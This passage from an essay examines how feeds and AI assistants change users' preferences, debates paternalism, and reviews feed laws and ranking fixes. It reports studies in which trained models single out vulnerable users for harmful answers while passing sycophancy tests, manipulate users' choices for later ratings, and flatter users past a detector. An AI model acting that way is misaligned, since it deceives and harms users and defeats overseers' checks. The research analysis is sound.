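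The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs then learned to cooperate with their future selves. The reward hadn't changed, but the selection favoured copies that had benefited from their own earlier choices. Q-learning, a standard method, had the same effect in three of five runs without this selection. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the result means that a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system.

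In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate. This gives some support to Lerman's suggestion that better prediction can speed up functional misalignment. But the simulation was programmed to increase readers' interest in topics they were shown, so it can't measure how strongly real readers respond. Regularly moving the programs between separate copies of their environment largely fixed the problem in the simple game but didn't work well in the news service.

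Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found related behaviour in AI assistants. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In some tests, a minority of these users could be led to reward harmful answers. Even when that minority was only 2 per cent of users, the models learned to recognize them from information in the conversation and gave them harmful answers, while treating almost everyone else properly.

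This would barely show up in an average over all users, and the models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training, or using another AI model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings, but in others it made the behaviour subtler or improved test scores without removing the problem.

In one setting, the model could get better ratings later in a conversation by influencing the user's decisions, and it learned to do that too. Williams and colleagues admit this setting was unrealistic. The simulated users were themselves language models, and the vulnerable ones came with descriptions that made them easy to spot. The results show that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it happens in commercial products.

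### Which version of the person sets the standard?

Suppose Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order her a burger. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this example to ask which Alice the assistant should obey. The question is harder if the assistant caused the change, perhaps because it had learned that soothing her worries earned better ratings than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her earlier self.

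Carroll and colleagues also describe Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first exposure at −100, but once it has changed him he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two rounds and positive after three or more, so over the longer period the system scores higher by converting him. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders that maximize long-run engagement have roughly this objective. They compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each.

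| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people into those who are easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds for good reasons |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that |
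| The person at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Can still reward influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| One version that somebody picks as the right one | Somebody has to pick |
| Every version the person could become, none of which may be worse off than without the system | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

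Following the preferences a person starts with can also end badly, even if it seems the safest option. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that serves his original wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Looking only one step ahead is also unsafe. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In Bob's case, though, a longer horizon makes the influence worthwhile for the system.

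Several of these objectives compare what happens to a person with what would have happened without the system, and any penalty for shifting users' preferences would do the same. It isn't obvious what "without the system" means for a feed. People who leave X's algorithmic feed for the chronological one still see accounts that the algorithm led them to follow. Someone who had never joined X would have got their news and opinions from other sources, which would have influenced them too.

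Preventing all influence would also defeat the purpose of some systems, such as a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues point out that the formal description of a case may not show whether the influence is good. Bob's ratings could also describe a man who dreads his first exercise class and comes to love exercise. Most people would approve of that change but object to the conspiracy theories, even though the ratings are the same.

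Carroll and colleagues doubt there is a definitive answer but are cautiously optimistic. People often manage to help others whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of which wishes count. However, a friend who helps usually has less to gain from the change than a company that sells the person's attention.

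## When is correcting people's choices paternalistic?

Anyone who changes a feed or an assistant to make its users better off has to decide what "better off" means for them. Users who disagree may call the change paternalistic, but many changes described that way don't fit philosophers' fairly precise definition of the word.

### What makes an act paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin's entry on paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual conditions. An act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, if that person hasn't consented, and if the only justification is that the person will be better off. His examples include a husband who hides sleeping pills from his depressed wife and a philosophy department that makes its students take logic.

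Interference can be paternalistic without involving force, as when a teacher is less than honest with a student about his limited philosophical ability. By the same reasoning, a developer who makes an assistant praise bad poems to protect the writers' feelings treats them paternalistically. Reducing sycophancy is mostly not paternalistic, because an assistant that criticizes a poem or corrects a false belief takes no choice away from anyone.

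People can consent in advance to being overruled later. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) gives the example of Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas for release. The people in Allcott's experiment who set time limits on their own apps did something similar, agreeing beforehand to limits that might annoy them late at night.

Whether a correction is paternalistic also depends on the reason for it. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o over users' protests was paternalistic if the company did it purely for the users' good, but not if it did so to save money.

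Dworkin also separates "pure" paternalism, which restricts the same people it protects, from "impure" paternalism, which restricts somebody else. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is pure, while a ban on making cigarettes is impure because it restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Rules about feeds bind companies, but they can also overrule a user by taking away a feed she likes, just as the ban takes cigarettes away from smokers.

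### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. It is a separate question whether the passer-by may still hold him once he knows about the danger.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this difference into a rule, quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980). Under this rule, the state may prevent conduct that harms only the person doing it when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary". The state may also step in temporarily to find out whether it is. This is soft paternalism. Hard paternalism also overrides choices that people make knowingly and freely.

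A prompt that interrupts a long scroll to ask whether the user wants to continue is at most soft paternalism, because it checks whether the choice is voluntary. A cap that shuts the app after she has answered "yes" is hard paternalism, unless something else makes her answer less than voluntary. Habit and impulse make this difficult to judge, because voluntariness comes in degrees and a viewing log doesn't record it. A uniform cap would also affect people differently, and for those in Allcott's experiment who had little trouble with self-control, it would mostly cut into time they had chosen to spend.

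In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) mentions two objections that liberals make to paternalism. The practical objection is that allowing it tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The other is that it violates a right to autonomy, whatever the consequences. An experiment showing that users of a capped app were happier a year later could answer the first objection but not the second.

### Harm to other people

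Mill thought society could interfere with an adult's liberty only to protect others. Much feed regulation relies on that justification. A regulator who enforces the EU's rules on risks to elections, for example, doesn't have to claim that an angry feed is bad for the person who enjoys it. Facebook's decision to reduce the spread of false health posts also protected people other than those who wanted to share them. Changing the hospital algorithm's target wasn't paternalistic either, since it corrected how the hospital divided scarce help among patients.

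Some rules that look paternalistic help people do what they already want. Dworkin discusses laws that limit working hours. Every worker might prefer a shorter day, yet each would lose by going home early while the others stayed, so they need a rule that binds everyone. The TikTok users who would have paid for their whole campus to leave the app, but wouldn't leave alone, were in much the same position. A shutdown they had voted for would carry out their own judgement, although it would overrule the students who wanted to stay.

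To justify a rule, its supporters still have to show that the harm is real, and the evidence that ranking causes lasting polarization is thin. People can also cite harm to others when their real objection is to what users enjoy. One way to check is to set aside the claim about the users' own good and ask whether the harm to others would be enough to justify the rule.

### Somebody has to choose the order

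"Libertarian paternalism" means steering people towards what is good for them without taking any options away. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) argue that some paternalism is unavoidable wherever people's choices depend on defaults and starting points. They describe a cafeteria director who notices that the order of the food affects what customers take. She could arrange it to make them better off, arrange it at random, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. The last option gives her no guidance if their choices depend on the arrangement, even though it sounds the most respectful.

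A feed has the same problem in a stronger form. X's system has to put some post first. Showing the newest post first avoids guessing what the user wants, but it favours accounts that post often and people who are awake at the same hours as the user. A random order would bury most of the posts users came to see. So a designer has no neutral ranking to fall back on.

Sunstein and Thaler's argument shows that influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that paternalism is unavoidable, as they claim. Somebody can choose the order of posts without choosing it for the users' own good. On Dworkin's definition, a company that orders posts to sell advertising influences its users without being paternalistic. The argument still defeats one common defence of engagement ranking, that changing it would mean starting to steer people, because the ranking already steers them.

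When planners don't know what is best, Sunstein and Thaler suggest three ways to choose a default. They can pick what most people would choose if asked directly, make everyone choose, or pick the default that the fewest people opt out of. The third is a poor guide for feeds. If only one user in ten ever changes a setting, at least 90 per cent will stay with any feed the company starts them on, so every default will look popular. Making people choose works for a simple question, such as whether they want a ranked or a chronological feed, but hardly anyone could sensibly choose the weights on dozens of predictions.

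Whether libertarian paternalism is actually libertarian also depends on how easy it is to opt out. If the opt-out setting is five menus deep and resets every week, people still have the option, but few will be able to make much use of it.

### Who has seen the true preferences?

Sunstein and Thaler want to steer people towards the choices they would make with full information, unlimited ability to think and no lack of willpower. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to inferring what people want in this way. Economists who use this method treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have without those mistakes. According to Infante and colleagues, this assumes that each person contains a rational agent with settled preferences, trapped inside a psychological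 shell.

Nobody has observed such an agent. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front. An economist may want to know which she "really" prefers, but wanting cake more when it is at the front isn't a mistake in logic, so correcting her logic wouldn't reveal which she prefers. In an interview in socialscience.international's *Libertarian Paternalism*, Robert Sugden complains that libertarian paternalists haven't explained how to find the true preferences they want to steer people towards. The same objection applies to the party host's model, which counts only what the considered self wants.

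Infante and colleagues prefer policies that make it easier for people to choose to policies that satisfy reconstructed preferences. This approach is attractive when the choice is whether to open an app. It gives less guidance about which post to put first, because the designer has to decide that before the user can choose anything.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2023) defends a version of purification that doesn't assume an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how well the person reasons. Someone who watches furniture-repair videos late at night but also wants to stop at eleven has conflicting attitudes, and an observer can see the conflict without supposing that a wiser self is hidden inside her.

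But she could resolve it in more than one way. She might stop watching at eleven, or decide that the videos are a harmless pleasure and stop feeling guilty. Either would make her attitudes consistent. Until she settles on one, there may be no fact about which she prefers, and a designer who picks for her isn't discovering her preference.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered another way to identify what a person endorses. In his 1971 essay, as quoted in Pomona College's course notes, he suggests that people differ from other animals in forming "second-order desires". A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wishing that one didn't want to watch it.

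MIT's lecture notes explain the idea through two drug addicts. The first wants not to want the drug, but his craving is too strong. The second also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls the second addict a "wanton", and puts animals and very young children in the same category. The two addicts might behave identically, so a system that recorded only their drug use couldn't distinguish them. Helping the first addict stop supports a wish he already has, but the second has no such wish.

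Appealing to second-order desires is more promising than appealing to an inner rational agent because second-order desires sometimes leave evidence. Most people with access to Allcott's time-limit tool kept limits that restricted them, so they showed a preference about their own behaviour by acting rather than just answering a survey.

It is less clear why the second-order desire should take priority. It is also a desire, and it may come from fashion or shame. Someone who wishes she didn't enjoy romance novels may only have absorbed her friends' snobbery, and in that case a service that hid the novels would be imposing her friends' taste on her. A feed full of self-improvement videos could also create the wish to be more productive and then satisfy it.

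### Standards that people could agree on

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel, lists several things that an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Gabriel finds problems with each of the narrower options. For example, people can want things that harm them or others, and they may adjust their preferences to bad circumstances. But a system that followed one developer's moral theory instead would impose that theory on everyone else.

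He therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. They might already agree on some, such as basic human rights. They might choose others behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society, or combine their views by voting. For a feed, such principles would probably permit a rule against promoting threats, which people with very different ideas of a good life could accept, but they wouldn't permit ranking opera above wrestling because the designers think opera improves people.

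*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, goes further and rejects preferences as the main target, whether they belong to the user, the developer or humanity as a whole. It proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role negotiate those standards. People already judge professionals this way. A librarian who refuses to lend a trashy thriller has done the job badly, and so has a doctor who prescribes whatever the patient asks for.

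Under the role approach, an assistant would be allowed to tell someone that she was wrong in a quarrel, even if she would enjoy hearing the opposite, because an adviser's job includes saying so. Whether a feed would be allowed to hold back gossip depends on whether it is more like a newspaper, a telephone line or a party. Nobody has settled that, and the companies, their users and the people in the gossip would presumably disagree.

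Negotiation is also slow, and most people affected by a system will never take part in it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems approximate the agreement people would reach, using shortcuts when time or computing power is limited. This is appealing because no party simply imposes its view on the rest. But a predicted agreement isn't consent, and a developer who makes the prediction may still impose their own view through it.

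### Four questions to ask of any fix

These arguments don't produce a single test, but they do suggest what to ask about a particular correction.

*Is the harm to the user or to other people?* This question comes first because its answer affects how to interpret the other answers. If a post endangers a third person, letting the user opt out of the protection defeats its purpose. If only the user is at risk, there needs to be a good reason not to let her opt out.

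Whether a correction is paternalistic depends partly on whose standard it applies. That standard might be the user's own rule, one that the people affected have negotiated, or the taste of the team that set the weights. Calling it "what users really want" doesn't settle whose standard it is unless someone explains how they know.

Correcting someone's choices is more paternalistic when he can't see the correction. A service that, without telling him, shows fewer gambling videos to someone it classifies as vulnerable may well help him. But he can't agree to a change he doesn't know about, or point out that he is a researcher who studies gambling.

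*Can the person easily refuse it?* How hard it is to refuse depends on the friends and information the person would lose, as well as the effort involved. A student who can delete TikTok in ten seconds may still feel left out by classmates who keep using it.

### Feeds for children and teenagers

Hardly anyone objects to all paternalism towards children. Mill's principle covered only people "of ripe years", and soft paternalism already allows interference when someone isn't yet able to choose voluntarily. Dworkin justifies parents' interference on the grounds that the child will later welcome it. That is reasonable for a child who hates brushing her teeth, although later approval is weaker evidence if the interference itself shaped the adult who approves. The case for interfering also weakens as the child gets older. A 17-year-old cares which of her desires she acts on, and may have firm views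 about it.

American courts and legislatures are now deciding how this applies to feeds. California's Senate Bill 976 bars a company from giving a user it knows to be a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), companies must also let parents limit daily time on such feeds, with a default limit of one hour, and from January 2027 must follow state rules for determining who is a minor.

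The law's definition of an addictive feed covers feeds that select users' posts based on information that a user provides or that is associated with the user or the device, with exceptions for things like searches and creators the user has expressly asked for. It doesn't mention addiction or engagement. A feed of maths lessons chosen from a student's viewing history would qualify, and apparently so would a feed based on a teenager's survey answers about what she values. An endless chronological feed from accounts she chose to follow probably wouldn't qualify.

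Meta, TikTok and Google argued that the law violates their freedom of speech, and on 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the provisions on personalized feeds. He accepted that removing hate speech expresses a company's moral judgement, but not that personalization does. He reasoned that a personalized feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

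The view that a feed only reflects its user's interests is half right as an account of ranking, since the company also sets the weights. The companies made a similar argument, and Davila answered that choosing to maximize engagement isn't in itself an expressive message. That may be the correct test for free speech, but a choice can involve a value judgement without sending a message. The view also makes the law look more paternalistic, because if a feed only reflects a teenager's interests, the state is restricting her choices for her own good. California has a better argument if feeds exploit impulses that she would rather resist.

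The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the law also violates teenagers' rights. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, objects that it stops them from using tools that help them find other people's speech. Davila answered that they can still search. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, replies in effect that searching is less efficient, and it doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. The companies took the case to a federal appeals court, and MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that in September they were urging the court to stop enforcement.

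On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial over harm to children, Meta agreed to limit how under-18s use Facebook and Instagram in a settlement with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. The main changes, which were subject to court approval, include a default limit of two hours a day across both platforms, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling (Fortune, 2026). Teenagers can also choose a feed that isn't personalized, and parents can make it the default, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

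| Question | California's law | Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm to the user or to others? | Mainly the user | Mainly the user |
| Whose standard? | The legislature's, unless a parent decides otherwise | One that Meta and the states negotiated; a parent can lift the time limit |
| Can the teenager see it? | Mostly, since the feed changes or stops | Yes for limits and prompts, but the public probably won't see the audits |
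| Can the teenager refuse it cheaply? | No, though she can search and follow creators | Not the time limit; she can ignore prompts and keep the personalized feed |

Both arrangements give parents, rather than the state, the final decision. They are close to libertarian paternalism for parents, who can change the default fairly easily, but they are hard limits for the teenager, whose parent may not know or care how she uses the app. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parents and does too little about algorithms designed to keep children from leaving. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance said that young people had demanded these protections for years. If that is right, features such as muted notifications partly carry out what teenagers already want, and only those who disagree can object that the features are paternalistic.

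Meta, not its teenage users, agreed to the settlement terms. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Jackson (2026) reports a related worry that some of the terms might not have survived a constitutional challenge if a legislature or court had imposed them.

According to the California Attorney General, Meta's limits for teenagers will tighten to one hour a day, and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., if rival platforms accept similar terms. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. Meta would gain from restrictions on its competitors, but the argument is plausible and resembles the argument for limiting everyone's working hours.

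Other cases have had mixed results. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Scientific American (2026) reports an award of $6 million, which both companies have appealed. New Mexico has won judgments of more than $900 million, according to Fortune, and Meta is challenging them. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled another case in October. School districts, which might have argued that the harm extends beyond users, have done worse. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* describes how a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four of them.

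A verdict that a company was careless doesn't establish how much social media use is harmful. Scientific American notes that some research compares social media's effects to those of gambling, while other studies find that young people who use it in moderation report higher well-being than those who don't use it. That difference could have other causes. It gives some reason to prefer a limit to a ban, but it doesn't establish whether the limit should be one hour or two.

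## Can designers correct the objective without imposing their own values?

Court orders and settlements change a few features at a time, mostly for minors, while the company that runs a feed or an assistant can change the objective itself for everyone. It can look for better evidence of what people value, promote different content, penalize particular faults during training, or limit how far the system changes its users. Each of these fixes still requires somebody to decide what counts as better, but some make that decision much easier for outsiders to see and dispute.

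### "See less often" as an anchor

A designer who distrusts clicks still has to infer what people value from their behavior. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) starts with one action whose meaning seems clear. Twitter sent users notifications that recommended tweets, and users could respond by pressing "See less often". The researchers assumed that nobody presses this button on a notification they value. They call the button an anchor because it lets them use a model to infer what all the other actions mean.

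In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose users press the button on 10 per cent of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 1 per cent of the notifications they reply to, then 10 per cent of those must be unwanted and users value the other 90 per cent. If they press it on 4 per cent of the notifications they click, they value 60 per cent of those. These estimates determine the weights on replies and clicks, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

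The calculation goes wrong if clicking makes people more likely to press the button. Users often click to find out whether they want a tweet, and only then know enough to reject it. If they press the button on 20 per cent of the tweets they click but don't value, the same 4 per cent implies that they value 80 per cent of the tweets they click. The researchers ran into this problem with three days of Twitter data. Until they allowed for it, most actions counted in their model as signs that the user did not value the notification. Afterwards, the estimated chance that a user valued a notification was 65 per cent after a click, 84 per cent after a click on a link in the tweet and 93 per cent after a reply.

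The method needs assumptions beyond the anchor. The researchers also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose, which presupposes that the algorithm chooses better than chance. The high figure for replies is hard to reconcile with the later study of X, in which people's likes matched their values but their replies didn't. Someone who keeps answering infuriating tweets may never press the button to see fewer of them, and the late-night viewer of repair videos wouldn't either.

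Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the designer's choice of anchor helps define "value". They consider the "favourite" button a poor choice because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Their standard comes from users' own rejections, as the designer interprets them. They checked whether the model's estimates looked sensible, but didn't test whether users were better off when Twitter ranked tweets by those estimates.

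### What platforms have learned from surveys and quality scores

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the workshop mentioned earlier. Five of the seven platforms there already used surveys about individual posts. One platform said its predictions of the survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers. A feed meant to rank posts by what people say they want therefore ranks them mostly by a rough prediction of it.

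Even a rough prediction of what users value can improve ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" when ranking political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Facebook also trained a model on lightweight negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Using this model in ranking raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3 per cent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. However, people also use negative buttons strategically to bury posts they want nobody else to see, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

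Quality scores rate a post the same way for every viewer, for example as clickbait. Their benefits to a company can take a long time to appear. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users, who viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experiments that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one to two weeks. A company that relied only on such experiments would probably have made the wrong choice in both cases, even by its own commercial standard.

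A company that surveys users about what they value still influences the standard, because it writes the question. Several participants had found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get significantly different answers. Staff can try different wordings until they find a harmless-sounding question that justifies demoting content they already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The demotions may have been right, since misinformation can hurt people who never asked to see it. If so, the company should defend them on that ground, not as something users requested.

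None of these signals has been shown to make people much happier. In the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues review, changes to ranking typically moved broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". Platforms can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but raising teenagers' general well-being is much harder.

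### Return visits as a sign of lasting value

Companies have far more data on when people come back than on what they say in surveys. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to use this data to separate impulse from lasting value. The researchers, who worked at Meta, assume that a visit full of tempting content draws the user back soon but that the effect quickly fades, while a worthwhile visit has a slower, longer effect. In their model, the rate at which a user visits at any moment is

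μ + the sum over past visits of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁d) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂d))

Here μ is the user's background rate of visits and d is the time since a given past visit. On average, that visit directly triggers a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through lasting value. Both a₁ and a₂ depend on what the user saw. The rates at which the two effects fade are b₁ and b₂, and b₁ is larger, so the impulse effect fades faster.

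In an invented example, half of the impulse effect fades in about 8 hours (b₁ = 2 per day) and half of the lasting effect in about a week (b₂ = 0.1 per day). An evening of gossip has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and an evening of repair tutorials has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4.

| Evening spent on | Extra visits within a day | Extra visits after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
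| Repair tutorials | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

The timing of return visits distinguishes the two evenings, though a count of visits wouldn't. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, enough data on visits can separate the two effects. The service can then rank posts by their estimated lasting value. This worked much better for users than ranking by engagement, but it was tested only on synthetic data, which can't show that real people's visits follow the model.

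The main doubt is that habit can look like lasting value. In Allcott's experiment, people who had been paid to cut their use were still using the apps less several weeks after the payments stopped, so habits can fade as slowly as the lasting value in the model. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. A student who returns to TikTok every day because her classmates are there would also look like a satisfied user. Relying on users' own behaviour over weeks instead of minutes is an improvement, but the designer still decides that a slow effect is a sign of value.

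### Promoting posts that both sides like

Bridging-based ranking favours content approved of by people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose 60 per cent of Democrats and 4 per cent of Republicans would approve of post A, while 30 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans would approve of post B. If the two parties are equal in number, A has the higher average approval, at 32 per cent against 29. A bridging rule might instead rank posts by their approval rate in the party that likes them less, which puts B ahead, at 28 per cent against 4.

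Some evidence suggests that favoring content that engages people across political lines selects better content. In a 2020 internal study, Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Twitter used a related method to choose among user-written notes correcting misleading tweets. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Twitter's researchers found that people rated the chosen notes as more helpful and that the notes did better at correcting false information.

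Bridging doesn't require the designer to say which side is right, which makes it attractive to companies that want to look neutral. But somebody has to decide which division matters. Twitter's method looks for whatever most divides people over a particular tweet, while a rule based on political parties could miss a religious or racial divide. Broad approval is also different from truth or importance. An accurate report of one party's corruption may get little approval from that party's supporters, and a complaint that matters to a small minority may not interest anybody else.

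### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest independent test of such ideas. The researchers held a competition for new ranking algorithms and had expert judges select three, then added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X to one of the five algorithms or to a control group that kept its usual feeds. A browser extension rearranged the other groups' feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election.

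| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarization (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives departed from type | Not significant |
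| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | −0.044 |

Taken together, the rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is roughly how much the gap has grown every two and a half years in the United States over the long term. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

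The study had ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time if there were no real effects. But the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, and the size is close to what two earlier experiments found, so the effect is probably real. The study may also have underestimated it, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll mainly on their phones. The study also couldn't measure what would happen if politicians and publishers adapted to a new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect them to become more constructive, though Facebook's experience with full-stop comments suggests that some would only imitate whatever the classifier rewards.

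Only Diverse Approval ranked posts by expected approval from both sides, and it was not one of the two rankers that had a significant effect individually. The study is therefore better evidence for promoting constructive content in general than for bridging in the strict sense.

People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase on X counts against the claim that a less divisive feed must reduce engagement. Stray and colleagues conclude that existing feeds don't necessarily strike the best available balance between profit and the public good. But the effect depends on the ranker, since Diverse Approval significantly reduced time on X.

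Users reported slightly worse experiences on social media (by 0.038 SD on an index), mainly because of Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). The researchers don't know why, but suggest that bad news is unpleasant, that people dislike having their preconceptions challenged, and that the new posts may have displaced posts users cared about. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

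A company would struggle to justify the new feeds as being for users' own good, because users were no happier and enjoyed the service slightly less. The better justification is that hostility between parties harms other people, in which case a small loss to users might be acceptable, as it is for drivers whose cars have pollution controls. That argument is also uncertain, because researchers disagree about whether affective polarization leads to political violence or weakens support for democracy. The ranker that moved down toxic posts is somewhat easier to justify, because it reduced polarization without a significant decline in users' experiences.

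The researchers, the judges and the makers of the classifiers set the standard in this study. The participants had agreed to take part, but users of a commercial feed would not have.

### A penalty for agreement

For assistants, Shapira and colleagues propose to leave the raters' choices alone and correct the reward. They require that training doesn't make an assistant endorse users' false beliefs more often than the starting model did. Of all the assistants that meet this requirement, they prove that exactly one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. A developer gets it by training on

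corrected reward = r − λA

where r is the original reward and A is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/s) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

As before, s is how hard the developer optimizes. m₁ is the average of e^(s × r) over the starting model's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers.

In the earlier example, raters chose the endorsing answer 60 per cent of the time, so endorsement scored ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and correction scored 0. Then m₁ is 1.5^s and m₀ is 1, so λ is ln 1.5 for any s, and the penalty exactly cancels the advantage of endorsement. At s = 5 the assistant endorses the false belief 30 per cent of the time, like the starting model, instead of 76 per cent. If raters prefer corrections, λ is zero and the penalty has no effect. The penalty also preserves the ranking among endorsing answers,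 so the assistant can still learn to write more clearly.

When answers vary, as real ones do, the right penalty depends on s. In the earlier mixture of mild and gushing endorsements, it is zero under very light optimization, 0.30 at s = 1 and 0.38 at s = 5. A separate penalty for every question would also be impractical. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising on average, so it can still rise on some questions if it falls on others.

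Detecting agreement is the harder problem, because an answer can support a false belief through emphasis without ever saying "you're right". If the detector misses such answers, heavy training teaches the assistant to flatter people in ways the developer can't see. In the 60–40 example, with the penalty at 0.41 and s = 5, a detector that misses a fifth of the endorsing answers leaves the assistant endorsing the false belief 50 per cent of the time instead of 30, and about two-thirds of those endorsements go undetected. At s = 10, the assistant endorses the false belief 84 per cent of the time.

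Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal reduces sycophancy when a developer picks the best of several answers. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their own more precise version. Its standard combines accuracy, as judged by whoever labels the false beliefs, with the habits of the starting model, which nobody chose as an ideal. If that model endorses a false belief 30 per cent of the time, the method treats that rate as acceptable.

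### Written principles and launch vetoes

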